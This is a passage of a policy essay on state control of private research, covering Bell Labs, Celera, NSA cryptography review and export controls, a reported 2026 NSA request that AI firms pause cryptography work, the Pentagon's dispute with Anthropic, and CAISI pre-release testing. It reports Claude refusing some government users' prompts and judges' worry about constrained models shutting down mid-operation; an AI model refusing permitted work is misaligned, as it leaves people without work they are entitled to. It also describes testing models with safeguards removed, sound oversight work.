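The estimate does not show that Celera harmed science overall. Researchers who avoided its genes may have studied others instead, so total research may have fallen by less. Celera may also have pushed the public project to finish the whole genome sooner. Exclusive rights do not all have the same effect, either. Nagler and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Sampat and Williams, which found that gene patents did not reduce later research. Celera's contracts may have been a greater obstacle because scientists had to accept them before they could see the data.

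Williams suggests that a government could have paid Celera a lump sum to release its gene sequences, which would have rewarded the company without the restrictions. Public laboratories instead spent money sequencing genes Celera had already sequenced.

### Why one company shared and the other did not

AT&T earned its money from regulated telephone service and could share the transistor without losing customers. Celera sold its genome data, so anyone who could copy it freely would have had no reason to pay. Today's leading AI companies are more like Celera, since they mostly sell access to their models and have no regulated income. AT&T's openness is therefore a poor guide to what they will do voluntarily.

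The antitrust suit reinforced AT&T's reasons to share, but it is hard to say by how much, because the company also expected to benefit from other firms' improvements. For Celera, the main outside pressure was the public genome project. A public competitor can put pressure on a company without any legal power over it, but it has to catch up. The genome project could do so because the genome is a fixed target and a public copy of a gene is as good as a private one. A publicly funded AI model would have to keep improving to have the same effect.

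Neither case shows how a company behaves when its work could cause a catastrophe. A faulty transistor could ruin a radio and a wrong gene sequence could waste a researcher's time, but neither could kill thousands of people, so Bell Labs and Celera never had to decide whether to report a near-disaster or delay a potentially dangerous product. The economic studies of Bell's patents and Celera's genes count only the benefits of wider access, which is reasonable for these technologies. With a more dangerous technology, the same openness could also help people who want to misuse it. For example, requiring scientists to publish within 24 hours would be reckless for experiments that make bird flu spread more easily.

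## Cryptography, where private research met a state monopoly

Cryptography is the science of protecting information with codes. In the 1970s, university researchers published methods that could keep a bank's records private or just as easily hide a foreign army's messages from American eavesdroppers. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had long treated the subject as its own.

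### The NSA's field

Until the 1970s the government classified the most advanced cryptographic methods, and few people other than soldiers, diplomats and spies used them, according to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996). The Second World War had shown how much a country gains by reading its enemies' messages while keeping its own private, and NSA officials feared that open publication would undo this advantage. Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982) explains that foreign governments might adopt codes the agency could not break, or discover that their existing ones were weak. Publication could also weaken American codes, because the equipment stays in use for decades. In 1982 the NSA was designing codes to last through 2030, and some machines from shortly after the war were still in service.

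No law reserved cryptography for the NSA. In 1975 a researcher with a National Science Foundation (NSF) grant asked whether only the NSA could fund work in the field, and NSF's lawyers found no basis for the idea. The monopoly depended mostly on the NSA's expertise and the lack of other customers. Bobby Ray Inman, who became the agency's director in 1977, told Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) that apart from governments, the only early buyers of encryption were drug dealers.

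### Secrets between strangers

Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages used to need a shared secret key, delivered safely beforehand. An embassy could send a courier, but couriers were impractical for a computer network connecting thousands of strangers. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a way for two people to agree on a key over a line that anyone could tap.

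The method works like this with small numbers. The two people publicly agree on 2 and 11. The first secretly chooses 3, raises 2 to that power to get 8, and sends the remainder after dividing by 11, which is also 8. The second secretly chooses 4, gets 16, and sends the remainder, 5. The first then raises 5 to the power 3 to get 125, and the second raises 8 to the power 4 to get 4,096. Both results leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 11, so both people have 4, which neither of them sent. An eavesdropper who saw 2, 11, 8 and 5 would have to work backward to one of the secret powers. This is easy with numbers this small, but Diffie and Hellman expected it to be hopelessly slow with numbers hundreds of digits long.

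They also proposed giving each person two keys, a public one that anybody could use to lock a message and a private one to open it. In 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT devised a practical system of this kind, called RSA. They offered a technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people asked for it.

The NSA accepted that Diffie and Hellman had not used classified material, but an internal history it declassified in 2009 records that the agency had regarded their technique as classified. British government mathematicians had found the main ideas by 1974 and kept them secret, but researchers in California and Massachusetts worked them out independently within a few years and made them public. Britain acknowledged the earlier work only in 1997.

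### A letter, two patents and a stack of grant proposals

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which had published Hellman's papers and was about to hold a symposium where Hellman's group would speak. Meyer warned that the institute and its authors might be breaking the arms-export regulations, which covered cryptography. He gave only his home address, but reporters at *Science* found that he worked for the NSA. Inman, who became the agency's director the day Meyer wrote the letter, denied that it was trying to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own.

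Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, whether he could go ahead. Schwartz found that neither the president's order on classified information nor the Atomic Energy Act's secrecy rules for nuclear data applied to this work. The Arms Export Control Act was the one real danger, since a talk that foreigners could hear might count as an export. Schwartz doubted that a prosecution under the act would survive a First Amendment challenge, but he warned that Stanford could not pay Hellman's fine or go to jail for him. Because a long court case would have been harder on his students than on a tenured professor, Hellman presented their papers in October while they stood beside him on stage, and the government took no action.

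Hellman had tried to avoid this conflict by asking NSA staff which areas he should stay out of, but they would not tell him. A researcher who wanted to cooperate therefore could not know which work to avoid.

The government used firmer legal power against inventors. George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device in October 1977. Six months later, the patent office ordered him to keep it secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It gave no reason, no end date and no way to appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. After protests and wide press coverage, the government lifted both orders in 1978. Officials had used such orders to delay some of Bell Labs' patents during the war. The orders work only on people who apply for a patent before they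 publish.

The NSA could influence academic research more quietly through grants. In 1977 NSF agreed to send it cryptography proposals for review, but insisted it would ignore objections given without reasons. The NSA did not foresee RSA when it approved the grant that Rivest later used to develop it. According to the agency's internal history, his proposal was worded too generally for reviewers to spot the threat.

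In 1980 Inman wrote to NSF that open publication of new work by Adleman and Rivest would probably damage national security, and offered to have the NSA fund them instead. Adleman refused because he feared that the agency would classify his results. NSF funded him that December, on condition that he report any result that might need classification and hold back publication for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it. MIT objected to the same terms for Rivest and negotiated milder ones. The White House eventually decided that both agencies would keep funding the field. If the NSA had been the only funder, Adleman might not have been able to turn down its money.

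The NSA also influenced technical standards. In the 1970s the government adopted the Data Encryption Standard, which IBM had designed, for its own unclassified data and recommended it to businesses. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, the NSA tried to persuade IBM to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. This made a brute-force search 256 times easier, because each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try. Inman publicly denied in 1979 that the agency had weakened the standard. The record is mixed, because other changes the NSA suggested seem to have strengthened the design against a form of attack that few outsiders then knew about.

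### Reviewing papers by consent

According to the NSA's history, Inman could do nothing, seek a law, or ask researchers to cooperate. He first had a bill drafted along the lines of the Atomic Energy Act, but it had no chance of passing because Congress wanted fewer military restrictions on trade and the Carter administration wanted to protect academic freedom.

The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980 at the NSA's request. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review of all papers on cryptography, partly because they could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. None of them had sought a security clearance. They also thought researchers would be more likely to cooperate with a voluntary system, and in 1981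 they proposed one for a trial period.

The NSA would consult the technical societies about which research areas to cover, then invite authors in those areas to send it their manuscripts when submitting to a journal. NSA reviewers would return each manuscript promptly and explain, as far as they could, any changes, deletions or delay they wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither the author nor the journal would have to take part, or to follow the advice if they did.

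Davida was the only member of the group to vote against the plan. He argued in a minority report that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applies directly to working systems. He also feared that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers under the system. It thought two had implications for national security, and it settled both cases with the authors. The National Research Council reported in 1996 that the agency had asked for only a few changes since the system began, and that academic research seemed to have suffered no lasting harm. Davida's fear of compulsion had not come true. But the low number of disputes is weak evidence that the system could stop a dangerous paper, because an author determined to publish could decline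 to submit it.

NSA officials told Wallerstein they worried that a "blockbuster" paper, reporting a radical breakthrough, might slip through and do serious damage. They also disliked having to review a manuscript while the journal's referees were reading it. Hellman pointed to another difficulty, that researchers give many talks about their work before they submit it anywhere.

Inman recalled that the review lasted about a decade and then fell apart as uses for cryptography multiplied. The National Research Council described it as still in effect in 1996, so it may have faded without anyone formally ending it. Inman later said that foreign governments had adopted strong encryption more slowly than he had feared. The theft of design data for the F-35 fighter had also persuaded him that weak private encryption could endanger the country. He said he would now ask how quickly the researchers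 could make good systems available. Hellman had regrets too, and admitted that ego, more than a careful look at both sides, had driven his decision to fight.

### Export licenses and a graduate student's lawsuit

Export law remained the government's strongest means of control. Most encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits were on the Munitions List, alongside weapons, and a company needed a State Department license to sell them abroad. The NSA advised on license decisions. The rules also discouraged strong encryption at home, because few companies wanted to make two versions of a product. Netscape was among those that did, and it gave foreign customers the weaker version of its browser.

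The White House also tried to shape what Americans bought. In 1992 AT&T announced a telephone that would encrypt calls, which could have defeated police wiretaps. In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt calls with a secret NSA method while the government kept a way to recover each key. Almost every written comment on the proposal opposed it. The administration made the chip a voluntary standard anyway, and AT&T put it in its telephone, but few customers wanted the phone.

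Software was especially hard to control. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free program for encrypting email in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, brought the main legal challenge. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish an encryption program he had written, and it told him that the program was a munition and needed a license. He sued in 1995, in *Bernstein v. United States*. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that the First Amendment protects source code as speech. She then struck down the licensing rules as applied to him, because they let officials refuse permission to publish without a firm deadline or a prompt court hearing.

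President Clinton had meanwhile moved most civilian encryption to the Commerce Department's export list, and Patel ruled against those rules too in 1997. An appeals court panel agreed with her two to one in May 1999. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules first. From January 2000, companies could export ordinary commercial encryption with keys of any length to most countries after a single government review. Anyone could post freely available source code online after notifying the government.

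The lawsuit was only one cause of the change. Software companies were losing sales to foreign rivals, internet shopping needed strong encryption, and in 1998 a private group built a machine for under $250,000 that could find a 56-bit key in a few days. Because the appeals court withdrew its opinion, the case left no binding precedent. In 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that source code is protected speech, but it did not decide whether the export rules were constitutional. It is therefore uncertain how far the government could go in licensing cryptographic research today.

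The NSA kept its influence over standards. In 2013 leaked documents led the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards agency, to advise against using one of its own standards, which the NSA had promoted and was suspected of weakening. This is partly why many cryptographers still distrust the NSA.

### The 2026 request to stop

By 2026, AI models could do original cryptographic research. On July 28, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two improved attacks that the company's researchers had found with one of its models. Neither attack affected systems in use. The next day Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought this was an ideal time for such a capability to appear. The world was already moving to post-quantum cryptography, which aims to withstand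 future quantum computers, and public attacks could show which of the new methods deserved trust.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, that they were making much faster progress than expected. The companies had not broken the encryption that protects the internet, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause.

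Accounts differ on what the companies did next. VandeHei reports that it is unclear whether all of them complied. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the New York Times coverage, which named only OpenAI and Anthropic. The Times reported that the NSA wanted any further work confined to a small team coordinating closely with it. Reuters reported on December 6 that Google had paused as well, in a story reprinted by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google's research had nearly stopped in November, and one said that Anthropic's had been on hold since October.

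On December 2 the NSA and two other agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography in use but posed no immediate and widespread threat. Eight technology companies endorsed the government's call to move to post-quantum methods sooner, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026). The government did not identify the affected systems. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

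In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, independent security expert Soghoian (2026) criticized how little the public could learn. NIST, which sets the civilian standards, had issued one short statement without technical details. The NSA had been the most useful technical source, although many cryptographers regard it as hostile. Soghoian understood that outside specialists who knew the details had promised to keep quiet and risked losing access if they spoke.

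OpenAI and Anthropic answered some of the speculation on December 5 in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models, and that the companies had promptly told the government. The findings did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They announced no pause, and wrote in the present tense that they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release. A company could stop its research and continue its safety tests, so this does not contradict the reports, but the extent of any pause remains unclear.

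### Clearances and a first look

According to the Reuters report in Geo News, the NSA is considering much more than a pause. It has shown the companies draft rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work in the AI industry and limit commercial users' ability to look for weaknesses. The agency would also see significant code-breaking results first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

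OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that encryption was a special case and that the government was right to decide who sees such work and when. Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies could do the same research, adding, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math."

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure of discoveries but opposes a pause, which would also slow the research itself. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for work on the foundations of cryptography, argues that anyone who discovers a threat to a system in use should tell the authorities and give defenders time to respond. But she argues that slowing research would give people less reason to trust a code, because that trust comes from experts having tried hard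 to break it and failed. Nor can anyone assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser also co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in confidence in cryptography, though her argument does not depend on it.

The best argument for a pause is that a weakness nobody has found cannot be stolen. Intelligence officials fear that China could steal the companies' work, VandeHei reports, and the companies are responsible for their own security. A thief could copy a finding in minutes, but replacing encryption takes much longer. Even OpenAI and Anthropic, which are hurrying, don't expect to finish replacing the encryption in their own systems until the first half of 2027.

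The strength of this argument depends on how soon somebody else would find the same weakness. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, foreign researchers could find weaknesses first during a long pause, and they would have no obligation to warn anyone in the United States. The companies' findings had also just prompted the government to speed up the move to safer encryption, so stopping the search could deprive defenders of the next warning.

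A first look also creates a conflict of interest for the NSA, which both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, so it might want to exploit a weakness before anyone fixes it. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict when it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The NSA did push for rapid repairs this time, but the public cannot check what it does with findings it keeps secret.

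### Would the 1981 system work now?

Wallerstein cautioned in 1982 that voluntary review suited cryptography because of three features that other sciences lacked. First, only a few dozen people worked on the subject, most of them knew one another, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. Second, the NSA was technically competent to judge their work. Third, papers that caused problems were rare.

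A handful of companies control the strongest AI models, so the NSA can reach the leading American research with a few telephone calls, which it could not do when the researchers were professors scattered across universities. But AI also lets many more people attempt the work. A customer who could never have joined the small community of 1982 can rent a capable model, which is why the companies are limiting what their models will help with. Foreign developers are outside the NSA's reach altogether.

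The NSA is still competent, and VandeHei describes it as the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test top models and handle an encryption crisis. It already examines some unreleased AI models. In 1981, the agency knew more about its own codes than academic reviewers did. AI companies now have models that can surprise the NSA, so it depends on the companies to report what they find.

Results that raise security concerns may no longer be rare. The NSA flagged two of about 46 papers in the early 1980s. No comparable figure exists for 2026, but researchers at two companies separately found serious weaknesses within a few months. Faster models will probably find more. If so, a system that handles each case by private negotiation could become overloaded or restrict the whole field.

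The 2026 findings are the closest thing yet to the blockbuster that the NSA feared, and the companies reported them before publishing anything, as the 1981 system had asked authors to do. Companies had less reason than professors to resist, since a professor's career depends on publishing, while a company can profit from a model without revealing everything it has discovered. They also want the government as a customer and an ally. Hellman and his colleagues learned that they could win as long as the dispute took place in public, where newspapers tended to take their side, but the public heard about the 2026 request only after the companies had reportedly complied.

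The request also went further than the 1981 system, under which the NSA commented on finished papers and nobody had to stop working. Authors who objected under that system could appeal to a panel whose members were mostly chosen outside the NSA. Reuters described no such appeal in the draft rules, even though under those rules some foreign cryptographers at American companies could have their own results classified and lose the right to see them.

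## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over terms of use

In February 2026, the company Anthropic refused to let the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use its AI model, Claude, for any lawful purpose without two exceptions. The refusal came months before the NSA, which is part of the department, asked Anthropic to pause cryptographic research. After the refusal, the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, a designation that excludes a supplier's products from certain federal systems and contracts. A federal judge in California struck down one designation, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other.

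### Two limits in a military contract

US intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Defense Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to build AI into its work.

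Anthropic gave the military looser terms than it gave ordinary customers. By January 2026 the terms allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. But they had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and fire without a human decision.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits. Once it had delivered a model, it could not alter it, switch it off or see what the military asked Claude to do. If the department had broken the terms, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from someone else.

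In fall 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department AI platform. The department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended them in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, arguing that existing law had not foreseen what AI could do with information about Americans, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

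On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put the "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

### From ultimatum to ban

At a meeting with Amodei on February 24, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. Otherwise he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act, an emergency supply law, to force it to provide Claude without the limits. He would be treating the company as a danger in the first case and as indispensable in the second. On February 26 Amodei publicly refused, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the department the access it wanted.

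The next afternoon President Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Defense Department and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On March 3 he signed the formal designation.

Civilian agencies complied within days. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected a request to use Claude, and the health department and the Treasury cut off access. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. The company estimated that the measures, if they stood, could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

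Negotiations continued anyway. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the department's letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws about risky suppliers

The older law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, dates from 2010, when Congress worried that foreign-made components would expose military networks to attack. It lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, weapons or the command of troops. Congress defined supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. The secretary must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify congressional committees.

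The newer law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and the head of any agency it covers can use it against a supplier of information technology. Its definition of risk is wider and includes the risk that "any person" may sabotage or manipulate a product so as to "deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how it works. The agency normally has to give the supplier notice and a chance to respond before acting, but it can delay both when national security is urgently at stake.

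Congress lets only the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, hear challenges under the 2018 law, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on August 27. The D.C. Circuit declined in April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military AI purchases during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It ruled for the department, two to one, on September 25.

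### Why the courts disagreed

The wording of the laws explains part of the split. Lin concluded that Anthropic did not meet the 2010 definition, which the department had once described as covering foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile elements. The D.C. Circuit was interpreting the phrase "any person" in the 2018 law, and Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, decided that this law did not require a bad motive. They took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arrange, operate or control, and "deny" to mean decline to grant, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). On this reading, the question was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in court.

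Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Drawing on the same rules of interpretation and on the law's legislative history, she concluded that Congress had aimed the law at "nefarious actors" who work by deception. She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor becomes a supply-chain risk if it is willing and able to enforce a contract limit that the department considers unreasonable. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's record pointed to other threats.

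The text allows both readings. Sabotage and inserting malicious functions are hostile acts, so "manipulate" naturally reads as hostile too. But Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item on the list, and in 2018 it wrote "any person" where it had written "an adversary" in 2010.

The judges were also reviewing different measures. Lin reviewed the president's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors and the designation under the 2010 law. She found that the 2010 law gave Hegseth no power to make contractors drop Anthropic from work unrelated to the military. The D.C. Circuit considered only the exclusion of Claude from the department's own supply chain, which was much easier to defend.

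Lin found that the government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government's lawyers stopped defending this claim, because Anthropic had no access to a delivered model and the department tested each new one before using it. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Katsas focused instead on the limits that Anthropic trains into Claude before delivery. He wrote that these limits had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users, and that a dispute over an overseas operation had left the department unsure whether Claude would work as needed.

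The incidents in Lin's account look minor. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some prompts until Anthropic and its partners worked out a solution. An Anthropic executive asked a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation, and Amodei then told the department that the company had no objection.

The two courts also differed over whether Anthropic had received a fair hearing. Lin held that the government should have warned the company beforehand, because Anthropic could then have corrected the mistake about access. The D.C. Circuit was satisfied with prompt notice and a chance to contest the exclusion afterward.

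Both courts accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety and that the government's actions hurt the company, but they disagreed about why the government acted. Katsas, quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), noted that the department had hired a company well known for its views, kept negotiating after Amodei published an essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, and acted only when he refused the clause.

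Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the same events. Officials had not mentioned a supply-chain risk until the dispute reached the press, and Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. Lin required the government to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused in private, and found that it had not proved this. Henderson did not decide that question because she thought the law did not authorize the exclusion.

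Katsas's timeline is good evidence that Anthropic's general advocacy did not cause the exclusion, but weaker evidence about the final week, when Amodei's refusal was both a contract decision and a public statement.

For now, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them. Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order barring contractors from other dealings with Anthropic. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Since 2018, the full court has reversed panel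 rulings that favored the executive in three major cases.

### Reliability and punishment

A commander who plans an operation around a piece of software needs to know that it will work, and cannot sensibly wait for the supplier's permission during a battle. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail, as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits.

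Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a similar case. He filed a brief supporting the government. He accepts that a company may criticize officials and decline their business, but objects when a supplier the military depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its product. Another argument is that voters choose the president and Congress, who decide what the armed forces may do, but do not choose Anthropic's executives.

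These are strong reasons to buy from another supplier, which Lin agreed the department could do, but weaker reasons for a security designation. An early analysis in Lawfare accepted that Claude posed reliability problems for the government, but argued that the designation went beyond the law. So far the D.C. Circuit has disagreed about the 2018 act. Concern about unpredictable models also applies to every AI supplier. At the May hearing Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other models.

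Anthropic's best argument is that the government may stop buying from a seller that refuses its terms and says why in public, but may not try to ruin the seller's other business. Anthropic pointed out in its brief that Hegseth "did not uncover a plot to sabotage military systems" or find malicious code or foreign ties, according to MLex's *Anthropic tells DC Circuit Trump administration violated constitutional rights* (2026). The developer may also know better than the buyer what its model cannot do safely. If a supplier that warns about a weakness risks a label meant for saboteurs, other suppliers will be less willing to give such warnings.

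Lin asked the government's lawyer whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. The lawyer would not answer yes or no. Employees of two of Anthropic's main rivals, OpenAI and Google, filed a brief supporting it.

### What a buyer can and cannot control

The $200 million agreement was worth far less than the billions Anthropic feared losing. Most of the pressure came from Hegseth's order to contractors, which would have made companies choose between doing business with Anthropic and with the military. Without that order, the government can still withhold its own business and bar its contractors from using a supplier in their work for it. These measures hurt a company that wants military customers but may matter little to one with enough private income, much as NIH's rules on recombinant DNA did not bind companies that needed no grants.

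The government's purchasing power also gave it no control over how Anthropic built or released its models. None of the measures required the company to change Claude's training, submit the model for testing or delay a new version. On April 7, about a month after the designation, Anthropic announced a more capable model, Mythos, and decided for itself who could use it. It briefed officials first and gave some agencies access. News reports soon described the NSA as deploying Mythos, even though the NSA is part of the department that had just called Anthropic a threat.

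The department used its purchasing power to try to get two safety limits removed, but another administration could use it to require testing or incident reports. Either approach works only on companies that want the contract, and CCIA warns that the D.C. Circuit's decision makes working with the national security sector riskier for technology firms. If fewer firms bid, the government will have less influence over those that stay away.

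Anthropic could refuse the clause because it had developed Claude with private money and had other customers. The contractors in the nuclear weapons program had no comparable say, because the government owned what they made.

### A company's limits compared with a law

Anthropic's refusal made a private company a limited check on the state, because the Pentagon had other suppliers. Hegseth told Amodei that many of them had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. Hegseth's January order required the "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so OpenAI probably accepted it. Its agreement reportedly also included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. Both men had an interest in what they claimed, since Hegseth was bargaining and Amodei was criticizing a competitor.

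A law against mass surveillance with AI, or against fully autonomous weapons, would bind the department whichever model it bought. Elected representatives would have debated it, and a new supplier could not bargain it away. A company's limits bind the government only while it uses that company's product, and executives can loosen them without a vote. Anthropic offered to drop most of its restrictions, and it had no way to check whether the military was following the rest.

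But a company can act faster than Congress, and it knows its own model. "All lawful uses" allows anything existing law doesn't prohibit, which is why Amodei objected to relying on surveillance laws written before AI could analyze so much data. Officials are usually the first to judge what is lawful, often in secret, so a court may never hear of a questionable use. Company limits could therefore help while legislators catch up, though they are a poor substitute for a law.

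The refusal also made the disagreement public. Members of Congress and voters learned that the department would not accept either limit in a contract, which they might never have known if Anthropic had quietly signed.

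## Testing before release, and the export-control order on Claude Fable 5

The Pentagon could stop buying Claude, but its contracts gave it no say over when Anthropic released a new model. Officials could examine unreleased models only because the companies had agreed to let them. In June 2026, the Trump administration used export law to restrict a model that government testers had already examined, and Anthropic responded by switching it off for everyone.

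### What government testers receive

In pre-release testing, a government or other outside body examines a model before the public can use it. In the United States the main civilian tester is CAISI, which belongs to NIST. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements in August 2024, according to the trade publication MeriTalk, and CAISI later renegotiated them to fit the new administration's priorities. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

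By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testing only the finished product would show how well it refuses dangerous requests, but not what someone could do with it after getting past the refusals. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings and after release. Specialists from other agencies take part through a task force called TRAINS, which had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

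CAISI cannot order a company to fix what it finds or to delay a release. NIST describes the result of CAISI's work as "voluntary product improvements". The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models similarly, also depends on companies' consent. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, an analysis by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues for the law firm Skadden, nevertheless describes the British government's role as more institutionalized than the American one.

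The public learns only what the testers and companies choose to release. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint reports on their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. NIST's May 2026 announcement included no rules on publication, and the Commerce Department soon removed the details of the new agreements from its website, according to Reuters reporting cited in The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports, according to Gizmodo. Anthropic and OpenAI have also sought significant control over outside evaluators' publications because they feared losing trade secrets, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026).

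Members of both parties objected to the pause. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, argued that open findings help researchers and warn businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. He wrote to the White House asking it to let CAISI publish wherever possible (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

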